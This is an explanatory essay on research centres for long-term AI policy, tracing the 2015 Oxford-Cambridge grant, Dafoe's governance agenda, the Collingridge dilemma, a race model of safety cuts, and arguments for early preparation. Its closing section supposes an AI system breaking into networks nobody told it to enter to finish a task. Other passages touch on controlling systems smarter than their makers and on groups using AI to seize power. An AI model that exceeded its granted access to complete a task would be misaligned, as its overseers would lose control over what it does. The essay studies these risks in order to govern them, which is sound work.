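# Research centres for long-term AI policy and the case for governing advanced AI before it exists

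## What is a research centre for long-term AI policy, and what is it for?

A research centre for long-term AI policy is a university group or independent institute that works out how governments, companies and international bodies should handle artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than existing systems. The early centres, mainly at Oxford and Cambridge, grew out of an older academic interest in human extinction and other catastrophes, and relied largely on philanthropic funding. Their staff write papers, brief officials, run workshops and train younger researchers. Ordinary technology-policy groups do the same kinds of work, but these centres start developing rules for a technology before anyone has built it.

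### The 2015 proposal

In 2015 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, applied for a grant to open a centre of this kind jointly with Cambridge. The summary of the application is 190 words long, and anyone can still read it as the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. (The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that dates from 2014, works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It ran the competition that Bostrom entered.)

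The applicants wanted to study the long-term effects of AI, the strategic situation once AI systems exceed human abilities in most fields of interest, and the policies that would best reduce the dangers. They would write the policies, and governments and "industry leaders" would enact them. The applicants called the centre "a step change in technology policy" because its staff would formulate, analyse and test rules for a transformative technology "in advance of its creation".

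Researchers cannot test a policy directly on AI that does not yet exist, so they have used substitutes. Sandberg (2024) describes several in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report on Bostrom's Oxford institute. One is a mathematical model of competing AI projects, in which a winner-takes-all prize can lead competitors to rush. Another is a strategy game called *Intelligence Rising*, whose players act out possible AI futures. Researchers have also studied the history of older technologies, including the atomic bomb. All of these methods can expose a policy that fails under stated assumptions, but they are much weaker at showing that a policy would work.

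The argument for the centre takes up three sentences of the summary and contains four claims:

1. "Bad actors", with irresponsible governments as the example, could cause great danger if AI develops without regulation or constraint.
2. The technology is a danger in itself, because its capability would have no precedent.
3. With earlier high-impact technologies, policy often came after people had put the technology to use, and catastrophic risks followed. Nuclear fission is the example.
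4. Safety strategies may take decades to put in place, so people must develop them before broadly superhuman, general-purpose AI becomes feasible.

The first danger is usually called misuse, meaning harm that people or governments do deliberately with AI. The second is risk from the technology itself, meaning harm nobody wanted from AI that fails or pursues aims its makers did not intend. The applicants hedged all four claims ("could", "often", "may"). They offered no evidence for them, which is reasonable in an abstract of that length.

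The argument depends most on the fourth claim, which has a gap. If a safety strategy takes decades to put in place, one finished shortly before superhuman AI becomes feasible would take effect decades too late. Either someone has to finish the strategy decades ahead, or some of the implementation has to start early too. "Acting early" can therefore mean doing research early, building institutions early (such as an agency with technical staff or a forum where rival governments already talk to each other), or passing binding rules early. Bostrom and his colleagues asked for research funding. If their argument is right, it seems to require more than that, though a reader can accept early research and still reject early rules.

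### Who paid for it

The money had become available only months before. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind signed it, along with AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then pledged $10 million. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2015), most of this would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk advised the centre, which became the Cambridge half of Bostrom's partnership.

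The institute invited bids for projects by individuals or small teams and, in a separate category, for new centres on policy and forecasting, according to Open Philanthropy. Staff at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, helped to review the applications. They concluded that the good ones would cost more than the $6 million on offer, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. On 1 July the institute announced that 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

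The Oxford-Cambridge centre received the largest grant in the programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the public record of the award, puts the recommended amount at $1,500,000, or about a fifth of the total. British readers met the same grant as a round £1 million, in the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). (The School is the interdisciplinary body at Oxford that housed Bostrom's institute.)

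Open Philanthropy, the field's second funder, was plainly keener on the technical work than on policy. Its staff saw some risk that any work in the field would draw attention to it and make "counterproductive regulation" more likely, although on balance they expected the grants to reduce that risk. Two years later, in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy judged that it would probably not have directly funded the six projects that dealt with policy and strategy. The staff did not name the projects and had low confidence in this judgement because they had reviewed them only briefly.

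Sources give different founding dates for the centre. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), a profile on the funder's website with later additions, gives 2015. Sandberg, who worked at the Oxford institute, gives 2016. The funder is probably counting from the award and Sandberg from the start of work. The name also changed, and by 2016 people were calling it the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre.

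### Governance, safety and superintelligence

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, which appeared three years after the grant. Dafoe had joined Bostrom's institute in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program, which Kumar describes as the main research programme to grow out of the joint centre. AI governance ordinarily means the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) also uses the term for the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems".

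"Advanced AI" usually means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across most kinds of intellectual work. Dafoe used it more loosely, for anything substantially more capable and more dangerous than the systems of 2018, a threshold AI has since passed. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The 2015 applicants used "superintelligence" and "broadly superhuman, general-purpose AI" interchangeably, and for their purposes the two were probably the same. Dafoe also used the term "transformative AI" for advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He wanted to include systems that fall short of superintelligence but still disrupt the world. He pointed out that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people at the time.

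Dafoe described a scenario that governance researchers would be preparing for. A year from now, a leading laboratory comes to believe that an intensive effort of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. Its staff do not know which ability will arrive first or how hard it will be to build the system safely. The laboratory and its government must each decide what to do, and what they could agree with rivals who suspect a breakthrough is near. Someone needs to have worked on these questions beforehand, because two years is a short time in which to devise an international agreement.

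Technical safety research would solve only part of that laboratory's problem. Dafoe distinguished AI safety, which is about how to build AI, from AI governance, which is about the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. If a laboratory discovers a reliable way to make an AI system accept being switched off, that is safety research. Governance covers whether the laboratory will use the method if it adds six months to the schedule, whether a competitor will skip it, and whether a regulator could tell who had used it. In Dafoe's words, governance research should ensure that the people building advanced AI have the "goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support, and organizational home" to build it for everyone's benefit. Sandberg gives much the same reason for the Oxford institute's move into governance. Its researchers came to think that a technical solution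 to safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems.

In practice, policy research and technical research overlap. Bostrom's summary is entirely about policy, but CSER announced the grant as money for "policy and technical research". One of the first three papers that Kumar lists under the grant, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, is a technical paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. More recently, a whole subfield has formed where the two meet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance* defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The subfield is needed because policymakers often want things that engineers do not yet know how to deliver, and often lack the technical information to judge which of their options would work.

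### Dafoe's map of the field

Dafoe divided AI governance into three clusters of questions and compared them to the work of building a new city. The first is like finding out the price and strength of steel. The second is like understanding what the developers, residents and businesses each want, and how they might together wreck the project. The third is like drawing up a plan for the best city they could all live with.

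The *technical landscape* of AI is what AI systems could do, when and in what order they could do it, and how much computing power, talent and data it would take. One question in this area is how far outsiders could observe whether an AI system is safe. The answer matters a great deal for diplomacy, because two governments that cannot check each other's systems will struggle to agree on limits, even if both want to.

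The second cluster, *AI politics*, covers the interests and behaviour of companies, governments, researchers and the public. Dafoe asks, for instance, under what circumstances a state is likely to take control of AI research, close it to outsiders, or treat it as a matter of national security. The answer affects the question about inspection, because a secret state programme would be very hard to inspect.

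The third area, *ideal governance*, covers what people would build together if they could cooperate, including the values a global system should serve and the design of its institutions. A sample question is which mechanisms could assure powerful governments and companies that a proposed system would serve their interests. Dafoe raised these questions early because he wanted to embed the important principles and mechanisms "today, while the stakes are relatively low", and because he thought rivals would cooperate more readily in the present if they could see a long-term plan they could accept. He goes further than the 2015 proposal by arguing for building institutions early, and his argument rests on bargaining rather than on a forecast of how long a safety strategy takes to put in place.

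Dafoe explained that the agenda concentrated on extreme risks because they are often more urgent to anticipate, because markets are less likely to deal with them, and because he was writing for scholars and donors who already cared about extreme stakes. He added that this focus did not necessarily mean such risks were probable or the most important. He also warned that the document covered topics beyond his expertise. His advice on choosing among the questions ended with a simpler rule of thumb, which was to pick whichever one grabs your interest and start "furiously working".

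In its annual report for 2018, Dafoe's group, which had become the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described the field as "in its infancy". The notice for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk Dafoe gave at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), contains the line "Solutions are needed by an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". In slides from the following year, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth heading to the 2018 map, "Policy", for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term steps. A later literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, sorts the research into problems, options and proposals, so much of the map now concerns what people could do.

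### What the main centres set out to do

The joint centre was related to several other organisations. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and it lasted until April 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders were the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped found the Future of Life Institute. CSER staff then drafted the bid for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In December 2015 the bid won £10 million over ten years, ten times the joint centre's grant. The Leverhulme Centre opened in October 2016, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

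GovAI, Dafoe's group, traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and the Oxford programme of 2017. It took its present name in 2018 and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. The Oxford Martin School now has a separate AI Governance Initiative. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with hubs in Washington and Cambridge, England, began at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project. Its founders looked at pandemics and institutional design before settling on AI.

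These organisations all describe their aims on web pages that are also meant to attract donors and recruits, so the descriptions are evidence of little more than intention. The stated aims still differ between organisations.

The Future of Humanity Institute looked furthest ahead. On its first website, in October 2005, it said it wanted to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". AI was one of several topics, and for some years the staff spent more time on the ethics of human enhancement. CSER's *About us* lists four aims: to reduce the risk of human extinction or civilisational collapse, to study such risks, to work with industry and policymakers on ways to prevent them, and to foster a community of people who do this work. Its programme covers biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

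The Leverhulme Centre, by contrast, studies only AI, but over every timescale. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, promised a broader remit than CSER's focus on catastrophe and superintelligence, citing autonomous weapons as a nearer-term problem. The centre's range has since widened. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists algorithmic transparency, feminist AI, automated warfare and the effects of AI on democracy, across the "near, mid- and long-term".

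GovAI turned to nearer-term questions because circumstances changed. In Kumar's profile, the GovAI researcher Jade Leung says of the team's early work, "We don't have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". The team was still spending most of its effort on framing the questions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world within decades, as "speculative at the time", and says the question now is what decision-makers can do about it. The group concentrates on current security threats from general-purpose AI and the more extreme ones that may follow.

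The centres also disagree about how closely to work with decision-makers. Sandberg insists that the Future of Humanity Institute always pursued its goals through research, though the Oxford Martin School kept pressing its researchers to say how their findings could change anything. LawAI advises decision-makers directly. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists consulting for governments, academia and industry as one of three core activities, alongside research and training newcomers, and LawAI's director advised the European AI Office on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two of its teams handle current American and European law, while a third, Legal Frontiers, works on longer-term ideas such as AI systems designed to obey the law. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative combines research and advice, and is led jointly by a social scientist and a machine-learning specialist. One of its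 researchers helped draft the same European code, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025).

Training has changed most. Bostrom did not mention it in his 2015 summary. When the Future of Humanity Institute opened a two-year scheme for young researchers in 2018, it wanted people who could work across disciplines, because applicants for its jobs had seemed too narrow. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that ten years of secure funding would let talented people expect lasting careers in the research itself. The newer centres train people for work elsewhere. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) calls the AI Governance Initiative a "training hub" for careers in government, industry and civil society. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant to the initiative of about £4.25 million over four years for postgraduates,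 postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty in technical AI governance. That is more than four times what the joint centre received in 2015. GovAI and LawAI also run fellowships, and both point to former fellows or staff in government posts.

There is a good argument for this turn whether or not one accepts the forecasts. A policy paper written for the wrong future is mostly wasted, but an official who has spent two years thinking about advanced AI can adjust when events turn out differently. LawAI has taken a similar approach in its 2026 research, which it calls "radical optionality" and which means favouring policies that keep choices open while nobody knows where AI is heading.

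## Why work out safety strategies before highly capable AI exists?

The 2015 applicants wanted to start early because safety strategies might take decades to put in place. Their full argument has four premises.

1. Safeguards have a lead time, which is the time between starting work on a safeguard and having it in force.
2. The dangerous capability may arrive before that time has run out.
3. Nobody could undo some of the harms that would follow.
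4. Changing course costs less early in a technology's life than late.

If all of these are true, somebody should begin now rather than wait until the danger is visible. The argument rests mainly on the combination of long lead times, early arrival and irreversible harm. If governments could put a safeguard in place within a month, they could wait. If every harm were repairable, they could let the technology spread, see what went wrong and fix it, which is how people have handled most inventions. The premise about cost is less essential, but it makes an early start attractive even to someone who is unsure of the rest.

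All four premises are empirical, though some are much easier to check than others. Historians can look up how long past treaties, safety standards and agencies took. The arrival date of highly capable AI is a forecast. Extinction is permanent by definition, but nobody can safely test whether AI could cause it. The claim about cost is a generalisation from older technologies, with exceptions.

The applicants also relied on two unstated premises. One is a value judgement, that an uncertain future catastrophe deserves money and attention now. The other is that work done years ahead would be of some use once highly capable AI existed. That is an empirical claim too, and probably the easiest one to doubt.

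### Counting back from the danger

If a dangerous capability arrives in year T and the safeguard against it takes L years to bring into force, work on the safeguard must start by year T − L. A centre that starts in 2015 will therefore be in time only if the capability arrives in 2015 + L or later.

For estimates of T, Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) cites a survey of 174 experts by Bostrom's Oxford institute, where Ord was a philosopher. The median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median date was 2050. The table uses both dates and adds 2030 for readers who think the experts' dates are too late.

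| Lead time (L) | In force after a 2015 start | Latest start if T = 2030 | Latest start if T = 2040 | Latest start if T = 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2020 | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
| 15 years | 2030 | 2015 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 30 years | 2045 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |

A centre founded in 2015 looks premature on every one of these dates if safeguards take five years to prepare, but five years late if they take 30 years and the experts' median of 2040 is right. The case for founding it in 2015 therefore depends almost entirely on the lead time of "decades", and the applicants did not say which safeguards they had in mind. A company can adopt a new testing procedure in months, but a treaty with inspectors would take longer.

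The table also treats T as a known date, which makes waiting look safer than it is. If 2040 is the median, then someone who starts exactly L years before 2040 will be late about half the time. A cautious planner would instead pick a year by which the danger has, say, a one-in-ten chance of having arrived, and count back from there. This is a good reason to start early even for people who think that the danger is probably far off. (Taken to extremes it is a reason to start every conceivable project today, which is why costs have to come into it as well.)

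Cryptographers reason in the same way about quantum computers, since a large enough one would break the public-key encryption in everyday use. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that people need to replace this encryption before anyone builds such a machine, and that doing so would be "neither easy nor fast". TechRadar's *What is the roadmap to a quantum-safe future?* gives the rule of thumb named after Mosca, which is to worry if X + Y > Z, where X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years the replacement takes, and Z is how many years remain until the machine exists. The rule includes X because a spy can copy encrypted files now and read them later.

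AI safety was in a worse position than cryptography. Mosca could point to viable replacements, so Y was largely the time needed to install them. In 2015 nobody had a proven method for controlling a system smarter than its makers, so L had to include the time needed to invent one, which is very hard to estimate.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known statement of the idea that technologies are easier to change early comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology, and that they seldom manage both at once. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge writes that people can control a young technology but "not enough can be known about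 its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time everyone knew the effects, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called the early ignorance the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later difficulty of making changes the "control horn".

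The Collingridge dilemma gives a reason to act early, because technologies become harder to control once they are entrenched. It also gives a reason to expect early measures to turn out wrong, because a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used. People who cite the dilemma simply as an argument for early regulation leave out the problem of prediction.

Collingridge argued that in the early years of a technology, decision-makers cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. They should therefore prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes are quickly found and easily corrected, rather than rely on better forecasting. They should also keep several technical options open so that nobody depends on just one. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest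 of Collingridge's thinking. Collingridge would probably have disliked the 2015 applicants' proposal to work out and test policies for a technology that nobody had seen.

Croy has a good reply on the applicants' behalf, which is that flexibility costs money and nobody can tell how much of it to buy without some forecast. If an engineer in 1908 could not have foreseen smog, he or she could not have priced a system for monitoring it. Even following Collingridge's advice therefore requires some ability to predict. Total ignorance is rare, though. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could forecast the car's in 1908. AI in 2015 was arguably also partly predictable. Nobody could have described the products of the 2020s, but it took no great foresight to see that criminals and armies would want a system that was good at breaking into computers.

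The control horn of Collingridge's dilemma also has exceptions. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson argues that late control has often succeeded. Countries cut pollution from cars after millions were already on the road. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of the dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success because a fairly small number of competent operators built many layers of precaution into their plants. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) while experts assessed the risk, then went ahead under tighter laboratory rules.

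According to Parson, regulators can catch up only if no sudden collapse or irreversible environmental change comes first. If AI posed no risk of irreversible harm, the history of pollution control would be a decent argument for waiting. Parson also lists artificial intelligence among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities, so regulators can easily target the wrong activities or too many of them. For high-stakes cases of this kind, Parson favours intervening early despite the ignorance, but only with controls that officials can later tighten, loosen or redirect. That would move some power from elected bodies to technical ones, which Parson admits raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

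### Why not make the system safe at the end?

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to delay the safety work, building the capable system first and then pausing to make it safe just before it becomes dangerous. By then, the engineers would know what kind of system they had and would not need to predict it. But this plan only works if the leading developer can pause without falling behind.

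*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show why a leading team might not take full precautions. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

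A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has safety level s, and one team cuts its level by a small amount ε.

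- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to its own chance of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would hurt them as much as it helps. This happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero with complete safety. It rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e).

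Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because knowing can lead them to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows, which is hardly any in a close race.

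Extra teams usually add danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. More enmity adds danger with no such exception. In the table above, five teams with no information about capability face a 60% chance of disaster, and halving their enmity cuts it to 20%.

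Armstrong and colleagues present this as a simple model. It has no regulator, every team dislikes every other team equally, and the teams never negotiate. It also assumes that teams know how to make their AI safe and only have to decide whether to devote resources to it. In reality they might not know how, which makes leaving safety to the end look even worse.

The model does not include timing, so it cannot prove that anyone should start early. But towards the end of a real race, teams are more likely to know who is close behind, and in the model this knowledge leads the front-runner to drop its precautions. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest are also too slow for anyone to get far with them in the last few months: building trust between rivals, merging projects, and steering research towards approaches in which recklessness gains little.

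A leader who is far enough ahead might still have time to stop, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, doubts that any leader would stay far ahead for long, because of spying. The Soviet Union had a summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb in September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists saw the British results. By one Soviet estimate, spies sent some 10,000 typewritten pages. Even at wartime levels of secrecy, Ord reckons, key ideas reached the rival roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. An AI developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos, the main American bomb laboratory, should expect much the same, with rivals just behind it and "almost no lead time to spend on safety and control".

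The main objection, which Ord raises himself, is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and it had unusual help from communist sympathisers in the West. He still guesses that spying will keep working for those who choose to use it.

Ord's report dates the first American bomb test to 1945 and the first Soviet test to 1949, so the Soviet Union was still four years behind despite having thousands of stolen pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved it only one or two years. It got the ideas quickly but still needed uranium and factories. A leading AI developer's spare time would therefore depend on what a thief still lacked. A rival who stole only ideas would need computers, engineers and time to use them, much more than one who stole the finished system. Ord's range of two months to two years is best read as an estimate of how long a secret lasts, and the lead itself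 may last longer.

Ord concludes that research on safety, control and ethics has to happen "concurrently with direct AI research", which is weaker than the 2015 claim that safety strategies must come before the capability becomes feasible. A developer could meet Ord's standard by running a serious safety programme alongside its main work and finishing both together. In 2015 the difference had little effect on when to start, because companies were already trying to build general-purpose AI, but it matters more for what the research has to deliver. Research that runs alongside development can learn from real systems, which makes the prediction problem easier, but its results may come too late for anything that takes decades to put in place.

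### Research, institutions or rules?

The case for an early start is not equally good for research, institutions and binding rules, and Ord's 2014 essay helps to explain why.

Ord begins with a reason to wait, which he calls "nearsightedness". The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one technique for making AI safe may find out later that a different problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the original problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

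Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. If a whole field is heading the wrong way, it is better to correct its direction sooner. Skills and well-run organisations remain useful for years, and an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in successive stages, and extra staff cannot speed that up much. Ord was least sure of this last point, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He later added a point from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt that if the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each hour of early work matters more. That makes some specific research worth doing early as a hedge.

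On the whole, the case for acting early is strongest for research. It is inexpensive, it commits nobody to anything, and if it is wrong, the main loss is the researchers' time. People also need it before they can design a sensible institution or rule. But by Ord's reasoning, researchers should spend the early years mainly on finding out which problems matter, and detailed solutions can mostly wait. Dafoe's 2018 agenda consists largely of questions, so it fits that advice better than the 2015 plan to test regulatory approaches.

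The case for setting up institutions early is also good, although they cost more. Institutions are slow to build, and a technically competent agency can turn to a problem that nobody predicted, so it depends less on foresight than any particular policy does. But institutions can outlive their purpose, and an agency that spends ten years with nothing to regulate may lose its best staff or invent work for them.

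Binding rules are the hardest to justify early. They have to state exactly what people may not do, and in a technology's first years nobody knows what that should be. They also burden people who have done no harm. Lawmakers do have a lead-time problem, sometimes called the "pacing problem", because laws take years to pass and the technology keeps developing in the meantime. But passing a law sooner does not solve this problem if nobody can enforce the law.

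In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 29 policymakers, academics and other specialists about European AI law for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). The respondents broadly agreed that whether rules stay useful as technology changes depends more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their technical detail or scope. The panel was small and included very few people from industry, but its answers point towards building institutions before writing detailed rules. Ojanen and colleagues add that the European Union designed its AI Act of 2024 to be "future-proof", yet by 2025 the European Commission was already proposing to loosen some EU digital rules under geopolitical pressure.

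A ban on something nobody does yet is one kind of rule that is clearly better made early. It takes away no one's job or product, and no industry has grown up to fight it, but lawmakers still have to know what to ban.

### What is early preparation worth?

These judgements about cost can go into a rough calculation. Preparing early is worthwhile if

p × f × D > c + w × k

On the left, p is the chance that a late start would fail to prevent the catastrophe, D is the size of the loss, and f is the share of that loss that early preparation would prevent. On the right, c is the cost of preparing, w is the chance that preparing produces a bad rule, and k is the damage a bad rule does.

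These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Let p = 0.2, D = 1,000, c = 5, w = 0.5 and k = 40. If early preparation would prevent 30% of the loss (f = 0.3), the left side is 60 and the right side is 25, so people should prepare. If it would prevent only 10% (f = 0.1), the left side falls to 20 and the right side is still 25, so they should not.

The danger is equally large in both cases, and the answer changed only because of how much the preparation would help. With these numbers the break-even point is f = 0.125, so two people who agree entirely about the risk from AI could still disagree about early policy if one expects it to prevent 15% of the loss and the other 10%. Writers who defend early action tend to focus on the size of D, but it would often be more useful to argue about f.

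If the centre only does research and nobody makes a rule, w × k disappears and the right side is just 5. Early work is then worth funding even at f = 0.1, and the break-even point falls to 0.025. But f will usually be lower too, because a paper prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. Still, funders can pay 5 now and decide about the rule later, when they know more.

The formula can mislead when D is enormous. If D is the loss of humanity's entire future, the left side exceeds the right for almost any f above zero, so the formula seems to recommend every conceivable precaution. But this holds only if k stays small. A badly designed rule might push research into secrecy or give the lead to a more careless developer, making the catastrophe more likely, and k would then grow along with D. In that case, the size of the stakes isn't enough to justify a rule, and people have to ask whether it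 would lower or raise the risk.

### The argument since 2023

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Science*, restated the case after support for it had spread beyond a few grant-funded philosophers. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and their 23 co-authors included computer scientists, lawyers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper asserted the inequality above in words: "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". It gave no figures for either side, so it is unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that early preparation works.

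The 2015 applicants worried that safeguards would take decades. Bengio and colleagues later thought that AI able to outperform people in many critical fields might arrive within the current decade or the next. They noted that the world had taken decades to confront climate change, and wrote, "For AI, decades could be too long." If they were right, any safeguard that needed 30 years of work would come too late, and people had to find ones that could be ready sooner.

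Their main contribution is a way around the problem of prediction. They propose that governments write rules in advance that take effect automatically when AI reaches stated levels of capability. If progress is fast, strict requirements apply at once, and if it slows, they relax. Until such rules exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments stating what safety measures they will take if they find particular dangerous abilities in their systems. In the illustrative calculation, a rule of this kind reduces w, because it does little damage before it takes effect. If w falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the right side falls from 25 to 9, and early preparation is again worthwhile at f = 0.1.

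It is hard to tell when a system has reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since it may do better in a slightly different setting or after further training. They therefore want wide safety margins, with the burden of proof on developers. They also estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. This is close to Ord's idea of safety work that runs alongside development, but it sets a spending target.

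*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) answers a newer version of the plan to leave safety until the end. Some people who expect superintelligence think the only problem that needs work beforehand is getting AI to do what its makers intend. They argue that nothing else will matter if that fails, and that the AI can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs, for instance, has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. But they expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches the human total. Institutions would not speed up to match, so in terms of the formula, technology would advance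 rapidly while L stayed where it was. If the past century had run ten times faster, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask which problems people cannot leave to future AI. Some arrive before any AI is able to help. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the better AI that came later. Other problems involve slow human processes, because treaties take years to negotiate, leaders serve for years, and officials need time to learn the subject. Much of what they recommend is therefore institutional, such as making sure civil servants can use advanced AI, designing legal frameworks for new problems, and agreeing beforehand on a "trigger point" that marks the start of the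 intelligence explosion. One candidate is the moment when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. All of this is less urgent if the acceleration turns out much milder than they expect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most original reason for acting early is that rivals may be more willing to agree to share power before they know who will win a race to superintelligence. At that stage, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has any reason to share. The race model also supports acting early, since its teams behave most safely while nobody knows who is ahead. But the winner would still have to keep its promise after the race, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging. The two governments would need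 ways to check on each other and punish cheating, which would also take time to develop.

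## Which dangers is early policy meant to prevent?

The 2015 applicants named "bad actors" and the "unprecedented capability of the technology itself" as sources of danger. Later researchers added structural risk, harm that arises because AI changes actors' incentives, for example by starting a race.

One ability can lead to all three kinds of harm. Suppose an AI system is very good at breaking into computer networks. A criminal can use it to steal, which is misuse. The risk from the technology itself is that the system might break into a network nobody told it to enter, because something there would help it finish a task. The structural risk is that two governments might each own such a system and each decide to strike the other's networks first, although neither wanted a conflict.

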